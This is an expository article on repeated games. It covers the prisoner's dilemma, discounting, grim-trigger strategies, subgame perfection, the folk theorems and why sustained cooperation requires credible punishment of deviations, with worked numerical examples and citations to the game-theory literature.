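# Folk theorems, punishment and efficient cooperation in repeated games

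## Repeated games, patience and equilibrium

A repeated game is a model in which the same players face the same decision repeatedly, and each can base today's action on what the others did before. Economists use such models to study lasting relationships, such as two petrol stations on one corner that reset their prices every morning. Sorin (1992), a survey in the *Handbook of Game Theory*, lists threats and cooperative plans among the things that appear once an interaction lasts. Players can sustain cooperation because each expects the other to stop cooperating after a betrayal. If that expectation deters betrayal, nobody has to carry out the threat. An observer then sees only cooperation and cannot easily tell whether the players are generous or are selfish with a lot to lose.

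### A single round

In a repeated game, the players repeat a one-round game called the stage game. The running example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect and cannot make binding commitments beforehand. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
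|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The numbers stand for everything the players care about, so a player who felt bad about cheating would need a different table.

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects. A selfish player is therefore better off by 1 from defecting and does not need to guess what the other will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, and it leaves both players with 0 when they could have had 2 by cooperating. *Lecture 15* of an MIT course on game theory (Ozdaglar, 2010) finds the same equilibrium with slightly different payoffs.

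Economists call that loss inefficiency. An outcome is Pareto-efficient, or efficient for short, when no feasible outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. An outcome is feasible if some mix of actions produces it. Mutual cooperation is efficient, unlike mutual defection. The outcome in which one player gets 3 and the other gets −1 is also efficient, because any change that helps the loser hurts the winner, so an efficient outcome can be very unfair. If two players took turns exploiting each other over a long game, each would average about 1, which is fair but inefficient because both would do better by cooperating throughout.

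A player's minmax payoff in the stage game is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, describes it as what a player gets when everyone else acts only to punish and the player self-protects as well as the situation allows. In the running example it is 0, because defecting against an opponent who cooperates with probability *p* yields 3*p* on average, which is lowest when the opponent never cooperates. The harshest punishment in this game is therefore to defect, which a selfish player would do in a single round anyway. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a graduate course at the University of Toronto, points out that this is a special feature of the prisoner's dilemma. In many other games, players could hold someone to the minmax payoff only by taking actions they would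 not otherwise choose in a single round.

### Patience

Payoffs in a repeated game arrive at different times. To add them up, theorists usually use a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 counts as 1.8 now if it arrives in the next round and 1.62 if it arrives one round later. A patient player is one whose δ is close to 1.

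Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, observes that the discount factor δ can represent uncertainty about when the game will end as well as impatience. If play continues after each round with probability δ, a payoff *t* rounds ahead arrives with probability δ^*t*, so its expected value is the same as if it were discounted for impatience. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten rounds when δ is 0.9.

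Discounted sums are awkward to compare with the payoffs in the table, so theorists rescale them. The average payoff from a stream *u*₀, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on is

(1 − δ)(*u*₀ + δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …).

The factor (1 − δ) puts the result on the scale of one round, so a player who earns 2 in every round has an average payoff of 2, whatever δ is. A player who earns 3 in the first round and 0 in every later round has an average payoff of 3(1 − δ), which is 1.5 when δ is 0.5 and 0.3 when δ is 0.9. A player's continuation payoff at any point in the game is their average payoff from that point onward.

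### Strategies as complete rules

A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that names an action for every history, including histories the player expects never to see. A history is a full record of what all the players have done so far. (This assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that players see one another's past actions exactly.) Even short games have many strategies. In a two-round prisoner's dilemma, a player must choose an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible results of the first round, which makes five choices between two actions and so 32 strategies. For five rounds, Rasmusen gives a figure of over two billion, which one reaches by counting only the rules that depend on the other player's past moves and ignore one's own.

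Four simple rules are enough for most purposes. An always-cooperate player cooperates and an always-defect player defects, whatever has happened. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. A grim-trigger player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.

Pair up any two players who use always-cooperate, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and they will cooperate in every round and average 2 each. Nothing in the record tells the pairs apart. The differences come out only after a defection. Suppose that a player defects in the first round, on a whim, and cooperates from then on:

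- against always-cooperate, the player earns 3, 2, 2, 2 and so on;
- against tit-for-tat, the player earns 3, −1, 2, 2 and so on;
- against grim trigger, the player earns 3, −1, −1, −1 and so on, for as long as the player goes on cooperating.

The equilibrium path is the sequence of actions that occurs if everyone follows an equilibrium, and all other histories are off the path. When two grim-trigger players meet, the path is cooperation in every round. The part of their strategy that responds to defection applies only off the path, but it gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

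### Equilibrium after every history

The definition of Nash equilibrium carries over to the repeated game, with whole strategies in place of single actions. No player can raise their average payoff by switching to a different strategy while the others keep theirs. This test is rather weak for games that unfold over time, because it doesn't require that players would want to follow their strategies after a history that does not occur. As Ali notes, it therefore allows irrational behavior off the equilibrium path. For example, a threat to do something ruinous to both sides could be part of a Nash equilibrium merely because nobody ever provokes it.

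In the 1960s, Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame-perfect equilibrium, under which no player gains by deviating alone after any history, including histories that would never occur if everyone followed the equilibrium. Theorists treat this as the basic standard for a credible threat.

A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when no player, after any history, can gain by departing from their strategy once and returning to it immediately. This makes equilibrium easier to check, because after each of the infinitely many histories we need to consider only single deviations, not the infinitely many other strategies to which a player might switch.

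Ali proves this for strategies that do not randomize. Suppose that some plan of departures is profitable by a small amount. Because of discounting, everything after some distant round is worth less than half that amount, so the player could cancel all the later departures and still gain. This leaves a finite number of rounds with departures. If the last departure is profitable on its own, it is the profitable single deviation. If it is not, the player can cancel it without loss and check the one before. Because the plan as a whole was profitable, this search must eventually reach a departure that is profitable on its own.

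The check is quick when both players always defect. After any history, a player who cooperates once earns −1 instead of 0, and the other player still defects in later rounds. Neither player gains by cooperating once, so always defecting is a subgame-perfect equilibrium however patient they are. As Ali remarks, the same holds in any repeated game when players repeat a one-round equilibrium after every history. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma but does not guarantee it.

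### When grim trigger sustains cooperation

Now let both players use grim trigger. Two kinds of history need checking.

In the first kind, nobody has defected yet. A player who keeps cooperating earns 2 in every round, an average payoff of 2. A player who defects earns 3 now, and from the next round on both players defect and earn 0, so the average payoff is 3(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

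2 ≥ 3(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

It makes no difference whether the temptation comes in round 1 or round 100, since the future looks the same from either.

| Discount factor | Expected number of rounds | Average payoff from cooperating | Average payoff from defecting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.3 |

In the second kind of history, at least one player has already defected, so both strategies prescribe defecting forever. As with mutual always-defect, cooperating once lowers a player's payoff by 1 in that period and brings no later gain. Mutual grim trigger is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/3.

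The threshold is low enough that, if δ is read as the probability of another round, selfish players can sustain full cooperation in a game they expect to last only a round and a half. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation pays *c*, lone defection pays *b* and mutual defection pays *d*, the same comparison gives δ ≥ (*b* − *c*)/(*b* − *d*). In Rasmusen's version of the game, cooperation pays 5, lone defection 10 and mutual defection 0, so the threshold is 1/2. He concludes that only extremely impatient players would be much tempted to defect.

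Grim trigger responds to a defection by anyone, including the player who is following it. Osborne examines the more natural-sounding version, in which a player reacts only to the other's defections, and finds that it fails. With the payoffs used here, suppose that Ann cooperated in the last round and Bob defected. Under this version, Ann must defect from now on, while Bob, who has seen no defection by Ann, must return to cooperating. If Ann defects, she earns 3 once and then 0 forever, since Bob will react to her in turn. If she keeps cooperating instead, she earns 2 in every round. She prefers to cooperate whenever δ is above 1/3, which is also the condition for the threat to strictly deter Bob in the first place. Under the correct rule, Bob also defects after his own defection, so Ann cannot preserve cooperation by overlooking it.

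Grim trigger is an instance of a general strategy in which players respond to any deviation by playing the one-round equilibrium for the rest of the game. Fudenberg and Maskin, in a 1986 article, credit this strategy to the economist James Friedman. It can sustain any outcome that is better for the players than the one-round equilibrium, provided they are patient enough, so steady cooperation is only one of many such outcomes.

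### A known last round

All of this requires that the players cannot foresee a last round. If they know they will play exactly twenty rounds, both defect in the twentieth, whatever has happened before, because they have no future cooperation to protect. Nothing they do in the nineteenth can then affect the twentieth, so both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so cooperation never starts. Rasmusen presents this result alongside the closely related chainstore paradox, in which a chain of shops gains nothing by fighting early competitors because everyone knows it will not fight the last.

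The result does not depend on subgame perfection, since Osborne shows that even the weaker requirement of Nash equilibrium leads to defection in every round. Suppose that in some Nash equilibrium of the twenty-round game at least one player cooperates in some round, and consider the last such round. A player who cooperates there could instead defect from that round to the end. The player would gain 1 in that round and lose nothing later, because the remaining payoffs would have been 0 anyway and a player who defects never earns less than 0. Deviating would therefore raise the player's total payoff, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

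The unravelling depends on the stage game having a single equilibrium. Osborne gives an example without unravelling, in which players have a third action and the one-round game has two equilibria, one paying 1 each and the other 1/2 each. The players cooperate, for 3 each per round, until three rounds are left. They then play the better equilibrium if nobody has defected and the worse one if somebody has. In the last cooperative round, cooperating brings a player 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 over the final four rounds, while defecting brings 4 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 5.5. The prisoner's dilemma has no second equilibrium that players could use to reward or punish each other at the end.

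Many people find the conclusion hard to reconcile with real relationships, and Rasmusen regards incomplete information, where players are unsure what sort of opponent they face, as the most successful solution. Uncertainty about the end date is not enough by itself. He contrasts a game that will end at some unknown time before a fixed deadline, where the longest possible future shrinks as time passes and players can reason backward from the deadline, with one that has a constant chance of ending after each round, where there is no final date to reason back from. With δ = 0.9, players who reach round 50 of the second game can expect ten more rounds, including the one they are about to play, just as they could at the beginning.

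## What the folk theorems prove and how many outcomes they permit

Mutual grim trigger is one of many equilibria in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Patient players can also take turns exploiting each other, or cooperate on one day in ten, and still have no reason to deviate. The folk theorems describe the whole range of average payoffs that equilibria of a repeated game can produce. Each theorem starts from a target list of average payoffs, one for each player. The target must be feasible, and it must be individually rational, which means that every player gets more than their minmax payoff. The theorems show that sufficiently patient players have an equilibrium that gives them the target payoffs.

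### The original theorem

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, finds some of the ideas in a 1957 textbook by Luce and Raiffa. He credits Robert Aumann with the first explicit definition of an infinitely repeated game, in a 1959 paper about equilibria in which no group of players can gain by deviating together.

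The original theorem concerns Nash equilibrium. No equilibrium can give a player less than the minmax payoff, because the player could always respond as well as possible to what the others do in each round. Conversely, if the players are patient enough, every feasible and individually rational target is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. The players follow a schedule of actions whose average payoffs match the target, and if someone departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. Patient players have no reason to deviate, because the losses in every later round outweigh the one-time gain.

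In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) illustrates this with a game between Rowena and Colin. Each year Rowena chooses between an even division, which gives them 10 each, and a greedy one, which gives her 100 and Colin 1. At the same time, Colin chooses whether to accept the division or cancel it, which leaves both with nothing. If they play only once, Rowena chooses the greedy division and Colin accepts. In the repeated game, they can sustain the even division if Colin will respond to a greedy one by cancelling every later division. Rowena then compares 10 a year with 100 once and nothing afterwards, so she divides evenly if 10 ≥ 100(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.9.

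Aumann sums up the theorem as "Repetition Enables Cooperation", but he calls any outcome "cooperative" if no player could have guaranteed themselves a better one. Under that definition, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is cooperative, and so is mutual cooperation.

### Theorems for credible threats

Colin would rather accept 1 a year than cancel forever, so his threat is not credible. Later theorems require subgame-perfect equilibrium instead.

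In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) used strategies that, like grim trigger, punish a deviation by returning permanently to a one-round equilibrium. His theorem therefore covers only payoffs that every player prefers to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that Friedman explicitly considered only Nash equilibria, although his strategies also pass the stricter test of subgame perfection.

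In the prisoner's dilemma, the one-round equilibrium gives both players their minmax payoff of 0, so Friedman's theorem covers every individually rational target. In other games, it can leave out many of these targets. For example, Rowena's 100 in the one-round equilibrium is the most she could ever get, so no outcome is better for both players, and the theorem does not apply to the even division.

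Aumann and Shapley (1994), in *Long-Term Competition*, and Ariel Rubinstein independently proved that when players do not discount the future, every feasible and individually rational target is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Both proofs date from 1976 but appeared in print only in 1994. Aumann and Shapley had long rivalries between nations in mind.

Without discounting, total payoffs can be infinite, so theorists usually compare long-run averages, which no finite number of rounds can change. A player therefore gains nothing from a single deviation. Punishments are easy to sustain because a temporary one doesn't lower anyone's average, including the punishers'. Some of the resulting equilibria are odd. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, mentions one in which the players cooperate only in prime-numbered rounds. This fails with any discounting because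 gaps between primes can be arbitrarily long, so the players eventually reach a prime-numbered round after which the next cooperation is too far away to deter defection.

Real people and firms discount future payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the same theorem always holds for two players when δ is close to 1. For three or more, they proved it under a condition they call full dimensionality, which requires the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. Roughly, it must be possible to raise or lower one player's payoff without changing the others'.

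They show with an example why some such condition is necessary. Three players each choose between two actions, and each gets 1 if all three choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The minmax payoff is 0, because two players can rule out a match by choosing different actions. Yet in every subgame-perfect equilibrium the players average at least 1/4, however patient they are. Each player chooses the first action with some probability, and at least two of these three probabilities must lie on the same side of 1/2. The remaining player can pick the action that those two favor and get at least 1/4. If *w* is the worst equilibrium payoff, this player can therefore secure at least 1/4 now and *w* later, so *w* ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δ*w*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ 1/4. The players have identical payoffs, so they cannot punish one player without punishing themselves equally.

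| Theorem | Kind of equilibrium | Discounting | Targets covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nash | Yes, with δ close to 1 | All feasible and individually rational payoffs |
| Friedman | Subgame-perfect | Yes, with δ close to 1 | Feasible payoffs better for every player than a one-round equilibrium |
| Aumann and Shapley; Rubinstein | Subgame-perfect | None | All feasible and individually rational payoffs |
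| Fudenberg and Maskin, two players | Subgame-perfect | Yes, with δ close to 1 | All feasible and individually rational payoffs |
| Fudenberg and Maskin, three or more players | Subgame-perfect | Yes, with δ close to 1 | The same, under full dimensionality |

With discounting, it also matters that the target gives every player strictly more than the minmax payoff. Sorin describes a game, due to Forges, Mertens and Neyman, in which two players have exactly opposed interests and a third has no decision to make. In equilibrium, at every discount factor, the two opponents randomize evenly and get 1/2 each, and the bystander gets 1/4. Another pattern of play would give all three 1/2, helping the bystander without hurting anyone else. But the two opponents would get only their minmax payoffs, so neither has anything to lose by deviating. The players cannot get close to this efficient outcome in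 equilibrium, however patient they are.

### The payoff set of the prisoner's dilemma

In the running example, we can plot Ann's average payoff on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. The four cells of the payoff table are the points (2, 2), (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (0, 0). By mixing these outcomes over time, the players can reach any point in the four-sided figure with those corners. We then cut away the parts where either player averages 0 or less, since always defecting guarantees at least 0. The remaining region is a kite with corners at (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3).

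The efficient payoffs lie along the two upper edges of the kite, from (8/3, 0) through (2, 2) to (0, 8/3). The general theorems exclude the two endpoints, where one player gets exactly the minmax payoff. On the edge that favors Ann, Bob cooperates in every round and Ann defects in some of them. Each defection raises her payoff in that round by 1 and lowers his by 3, so Bob's average payoff falls from 2 to 0 as Ann's rises from 2 to 8/3.

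Some of these efficient outcomes are very unequal. If Ann defects in three rounds out of five while Bob always cooperates, she averages 2.6 and he averages 0.2. Bob would do worse by defecting, because permanent mutual defection would leave him with 0. Ann and Bob agree that the outcome should be on the upper edges but disagree about which point it should be.

Patient players can also sustain every point inside the kite, though all of these points are inefficient. If they cooperate in every tenth round and defect in the other nine, each averages about 0.2, a tenth of what they could have. Neither has a reason to deviate, because a player who defects in the tenth round would lose the later cooperation that produces this 0.2. The kite covers two-thirds of the area of the feasible set, so requiring equilibrium removes only the third in which some player would do better by always defecting.

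The theorems therefore show that efficient play is possible among selfish players, but do not predict it. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe the typical set of equilibrium outcomes as "essentially unrestricted". Sorin (2023) distinguishes enabling cooperation from enforcing it, which he calls "an altogether different requirement". He and Aumann proved a result of the second kind in 1989, but only for two-player games of common interest, and they had to assume that players have limited memories and are slightly unsure what type of opponent they face. The prisoner's dilemma is not a game of common interest, since each player's favorite outcome is the other's worst.

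### How much patience is enough

In these theorems, each target has a threshold below 1, and players whose δ exceeds it can sustain that target. A single threshold may not work for every target. In Aumann's game, Rowena and Colin can sustain the even division only if δ is at least 0.9, while the greedy division requires no patience because it is a one-round equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, note that at any fixed δ below 1, there are typically some individually rational payoffs that no equilibrium produces.

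The prisoner's dilemma is an exception. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give a version of the game in which the players defect in every round of every equilibrium if δ is below 1/2, but many other equilibria appear at 1/2. In the running example, the jump comes at 1/3, the threshold for mutual grim trigger. If the players can hold a public lottery before they start, the whole kite becomes available at that threshold.

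Suppose δ is exactly 1/3. Grim trigger gives the players 2 each, and constant defection gives them 0 each. In a third plan, Ann defects against Bob in the first round while he cooperates, both cooperate from then on, and any departure from the plan leads to permanent defection. Ann averages (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 2 = 8/3. Bob averages (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 2 = 0, which is also what he would get by defecting in the first round, so he is just willing to follow the plan. With the roles reversed, Bob gets 8/3 and Ann gets 0. These four plans give the four corners of the kite, and lotteries among them give every point in between as an expected payoff. Players who are barely patient enough to cooperate can therefore also sustain every inefficient or unequal outcome in the kite.

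The δ required depends on the timing of payoffs. Suppose instead that a public coin toss picks the actions in every round, with the same probabilities each time. A player whose average payoff is *v* can gain 1 by defecting when it is time to cooperate, but then loses an average of *v* in every later round. Cooperating is worthwhile only if δ ≥ 1/(1 + *v*). Bob's average of 0.2 then requires a δ of at least 5/6, because he always faces further exploitation. In the lottery version, Ann exploits him at the start, if at all, and the cooperation that follows gives him a reason to stay.

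Public lotteries simplify the mathematics, but the general theorems do not depend on them. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) explain that when δ is close enough to 1, players can produce the same average payoffs with a fixed sequence of actions, and can arrange the sequence so that the continuation payoffs always stay close to the target.

Even an infinite game with very patient players may have only one equilibrium payoff if their patience later declines. Benoît and Krishna consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. The discount factor can start arbitrarily close to 1 but falls toward 1/2 as the game goes on. If a lone defector gets 4, the players can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs, but if a lone defector gets 5, they can only defect. This is because, by the formula for grim trigger, cooperation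 requires a discount factor of at least (4 − 2)/4 = 1/2 in the first case, which the players always have, and (5 − 2)/5 = 3/5 in the second, which they eventually lack. From that point on they defect, and cooperation unravels backward to the first round.

### Games with a known last round

A folk theorem can also hold in a finitely repeated game. Osborne's example of a finite game without unravelling is a case of a general result that Benoît and Krishna proved in 1985. The result applies when each player has two stage-game equilibria that give them different payoffs, and no two players' payoffs always rise and fall together. As the number of rounds grows and δ approaches 1, the subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs come to cover all feasible and individually rational payoffs.

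Lones Smith later weakened the condition. It is enough for one player to have two different equilibrium payoffs if the others can use the difference to control that player's behavior. Controlling that behavior must then let them vary a second player's payoff, and so on through the group. Sorin's 1992 survey explains that for Nash equilibrium, each player needs only one stage-game equilibrium that pays them more than their minmax payoff. The prisoner's dilemma meets none of these conditions.

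Benoît and Krishna (1998) treat any repeated game as a finite number of rounds followed by an "end-game". They show that a folk theorem holds whenever the end-game has several equilibria that differ enough to deter deviations in the last few rounds. In earlier rounds, the players can rely on punishments within the repeated game itself.

They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gains 3 by defecting against a cooperator. Before the game starts, the players deposit money in a joint account that will hold 8 at the end. After the last round, each proposes a division of the money, and they receive it only if the proposals match. An even split is an equilibrium of this final step, and so is giving all 8 to either player. The players can therefore plan to split the money evenly if both have behaved and to give a late defector nothing. The defector would lose 4, more than the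 3 gained by defecting. With this addition, sufficiently patient players in a long enough game can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs. The deposits can be tiny because they earn interest. With δ = 0.9 and a hundred rounds, each player needs to put in less than 0.0001.

### Attempts to narrow the range

Theorists have looked for reasonable extra requirements that would rule out most of these equilibria. One approach, for games with a known last round, is to suppose that each player has a small chance of being irrational in some specified way. Earlier models of this kind seemed to have far fewer equilibria, but Fudenberg and Maskin proved for two-player games that equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any feasible and individually rational payoffs, however small the chance of irrationality, if the form of irrationality is chosen to suit those payoffs. They suggested that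 one might still judge an equilibrium by how plausible the necessary irrationality is. Benoît and Krishna showed that this does not narrow the range of payoffs, because a single kind of irrational player, one who is indifferent among all outcomes, is enough to support all of them.

In the standard theory, players may tailor their strategies to an exact discount factor δ that all of them know. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, consider this assumption too strong, since people are often unsure how long a relationship will last. They define a Blackwell equilibrium as a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold. The name refers to David Blackwell, who introduced a similar idea in 1962 for problems with a single decision maker.

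This requirement restricts how players can randomize. A player will randomize between two actions only if both give the same expected total payoff. Ordinarily one action could give a lower payoff now if it led to better treatment later, but how much better that treatment must be depends on δ. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that in a Blackwell equilibrium the two actions must give the same expected payoff in the current round. The difference between the two total payoffs is a power series in δ. If it is zero over an interval of discount factors, every term must be zero, including the one for the current round.

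As a result, players can no longer use some of the harshest punishments, which require them to randomize between actions that give them different payoffs. In one of the paper's examples, the lowest payoff that others can force on a player rises from 1/2 to 3/4. When players see one another's actions exactly, this higher minimum is the only change. Under a full-dimensionality condition, patient players can still reach every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than this minimum in a Blackwell equilibrium.

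In the prisoner's dilemma the payoff floor stays the same, because the harshest punishment is to defect. Every feasible and individually rational payoff remains possible, so outcomes can range from full cooperation to cooperation in one round in ten. The requirement is much more restrictive when players see one another's actions imperfectly. If each player gets only private signals of the other's actions, and the errors in those signals are independent, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round.

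## Why efficient play needs a response to deviation

Grim trigger and the other strategies behind the folk theorems all include a response to deviation. Selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma need such a response to sustain cooperation, because defecting is always the best choice in a single round. If a player's choices cannot affect how the other plays later, that player will defect in every round.

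### Play that ignores the past

Suppose Ann and Bob follow a fixed schedule whatever happens, such as cooperating on weekdays and defecting at weekends. If Ann deviates for one round, Bob's later actions stay the same, so her payoff changes only in that round. She therefore gains from deviating exactly when she would gain from it in the stage game, which is the same game played once. The same is true of Bob, so the schedule can be an equilibrium of the repeated game only if their actions in each round form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect in every round, however patient they are.

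Two players who always cooperate each earn the efficient payoff of 2 per round, but their strategies are not an equilibrium. Either player could earn 3 in every round by defecting, because the other would keep cooperating.

In a repeated game, yesterday's defection changes neither today's options nor today's payoffs. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, call strategies that depend on such events "punishment strategies" and note that they greatly enlarge the set of equilibrium outcomes. A Markov strategy depends only on past events that still affect payoffs. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, defend this restriction partly because it produces the simplest behavior consistent with rationality and treats bygones as bygones. It also excludes what they call bootstrapping, where each player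 pays attention to some event only because the others do. Mutual grim trigger is an example, since Ann treats an old defection as a reason to defect only because she expects Bob to do the same.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, consider the argument that the past is sunk and so should not affect later play. They call this view extreme because it would rule out all threats, and repetition could then not sustain cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who ignore the past in this way can only defect.

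### How large the loss must be

Let *u* be a player's payoff this round from conforming to the equilibrium, and let *g* be the extra amount the player could get this round from the best deviation. Let *V* be the player's continuation payoff from the next round onward after conforming, and *W* the continuation payoff after deviating. The average payoff gives weight 1 − δ to this round and weight δ to everything later, so the player is willing to conform when

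(1 − δ)*u* + δ*V* ≥ (1 − δ)(*u* + *g*) + δ*W*.

Subtracting (1 − δ)*u* + δ*W* from both sides and dividing by δ gives

*V* − *W* ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ) × *g*.

If *g* is positive, the right-hand side is positive too, so *W* must be lower than *V*. Players can therefore sustain an outcome that someone is tempted to deviate from only if deviating would lower that person's continuation payoff. Ali compares this to an employer promising a worker future payments, except that here nobody pays a wage. The promised payoffs have to come from later play in the same game, and that play must itself be an equilibrium.

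In the running example, *g* is 1 and *V* is 2 when the players always cooperate. If δ is 0.9, the required drop is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Suppose Ann and Bob respond to any defection by both defecting for one round and then cooperating again. The defector's continuation payoff is then 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The drop is 0.2, nearly twice what is needed.

A drop of 0.11 can offset a gain of 1 because it is a loss in the average payoff over the whole future. If the entire loss falls in the next round, it has to be 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Carroll (2021) illustrates the principle in *Dynamic Incentives in Incompletely Specified Environments*, where a player will give up a gain of 3 now for a promised reward of 3/δ later. A round of mutual defection lowers each player's payoff by 2, which is more than the 1.11 needed.

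### Severity and patience

Less patient players need harsher punishments. If the punishment is one round of mutual defection, the drop is 2(1 − δ), which is at least (1 − δ)/δ when δ ≥ 1/2. With grim trigger the drop is 2, so the threshold falls to 1/3. Punishments of intermediate length have thresholds in between.

| Rounds of mutual defection after a deviation | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Drop in continuation payoff at δ = 0.9 |
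|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| All later rounds | 0.33 | 2.00 |

The second and third rounds of punishment achieve most of what grim trigger can, because players this impatient care little about later rounds. Below 1/3, no punishment can sustain steady cooperation, because a player can always average at least 0 by defecting, which limits the drop to 2.

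At δ = 0.9, however, grim trigger is eighteen times as severe as it needs to be. Players can soften it by using a public lottery to decide whether to punish, as in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990). If a defection led to permanent mutual defection with probability 1/18, and the players otherwise ignored it, the expected drop would be 2/18, which is the required 0.11.

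Players can sometimes punish each other more harshly than by repeating the one-round equilibrium. *Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) presents an example by Dilip Abreu in which two firms choose low, medium or high output. They earn 10 each if both choose low output, but a firm that switches to medium gets 15. In the one-round equilibrium, both choose medium and earn 7. Permanently returning to this equilibrium lowers a deviator's payoff by 3 a round, so by the inequality it deters deviation if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ)/δ, or δ ≥ 5/8. The firms could instead both produce high output for one round, losing 15 each, and then return to low output, which works if δ ≥ 3/5. A third punishment, which gives the deviator −4 in the first round and 3 in every later round, works if δ ≥ 4/7.

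These thresholds are close together because the firms must also be willing to carry out the punishment. One round of high output would deter the original deviation at any δ above 1/5, but the firms need more patience than that to accept the loss of 15 when either could avoid it by cutting its own output.

### Punishment, withheld rewards and harm at one's own cost

In this theory, a punishment is any change in later play after a deviation that leaves the deviator with a lower continuation payoff than conforming would have. This is broader than the everyday meaning, and includes a customer's decision to stop buying from a careless shop as well as a rival's ruinous price war.

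It also covers withholding a reward. In another of Ray's examples, two players meet twice. In the first round they can get 5 each, but either could get 6 by deviating. The second round, like the last round of Osborne's finite game, has two equilibria. One gives each player 4 and the other gives each player 1, and the players plan to choose the better one only if neither deviated in the first round. A player who deviates gains 1 now and loses 3 in the second round, so the plan works if 3δ ≥ 1. We could call the 4 normal and the fall to 1 a punishment, or call the 1 normal and the rise to 4 a reward. The players' actions are the same either way, and so is the inequality, because it depends only on the difference between *V* and *W*.

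The prisoner's dilemma fits both descriptions. Ann's cooperation raises Bob's payoff by 3 whatever he does, from −1 to 2 if he cooperates and from 0 to 3 if he defects. When she defects in response to his defection, she withholds this benefit, which is also the harshest thing she can do to him.

A punishment is costly if it also lowers the punisher's payoff compared with letting the deviation pass. The inequality does not require punishments to be costly. Suppose Bob has just defected and δ is 0.9. The table compares some responses with continuing to cooperate. In penance, Bob cooperates for one round while Ann defects, and then both cooperate.

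| Response | Change in Bob's continuation payoff | Change in Ann's continuation payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Let it pass | 0 | 0 |
| One round of mutual defection | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| One round of penance | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Permanent mutual defection | −2 | −2 |

Every response except letting the deviation pass lowers Bob's payoff by more than 0.11, so any of them would have been enough to deter him. Mutual defection also hurts Ann, and Farrell and Maskin object to such punishments because they hurt the innocent along with the guilty. But it hurts her only in comparison with both of them returning to cooperation. Within the round she sacrifices nothing, since defecting is her best reply if Bob defects. Penance hurts Bob more than a round of mutual defection would, and Ann profits from it.

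In some games, however, the only punishment that works also hurts the punisher. Ali gives an example called "Destroy the World". Ann and Bob can get 5 each, but Ann can deviate to get 6, which leaves Bob with 2. Bob's only other action gives Ann 0 and himself −10 whatever she does. Ann gets at least 5 in every round unless he uses it, so he can deter her only by threatening to use it. Using it for one round at δ = 0.9 would lower her average payoff by 0.5 and his by 1.5, compared with 5 each in every round.

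Revenge is defined by its motive. A vengeful player wants the other to suffer for what they did, and values that suffering for its own sake. Such a player would need a different payoff table, as would a player who felt bad about cheating. A selfish grim-trigger player responds to a defection only because the other player is about to defect too, and would cooperate if that gave a higher payoff. Revenge can deter a deviation if the deviator expects it and it would reduce their payoff enough. Unexpected revenge can't deter the act that provoked it, though it may change what people expect next time.

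### Games that need no threats

If nobody can gain from a one-round deviation, *g* is zero or negative, and the inequality holds even when *V* and *W* are equal. Manea (2016) notes in *Repeated Games* that players can sustain a stage-game equilibrium with constant continuation payoffs, meaning that today's play doesn't affect anyone's later payoffs.

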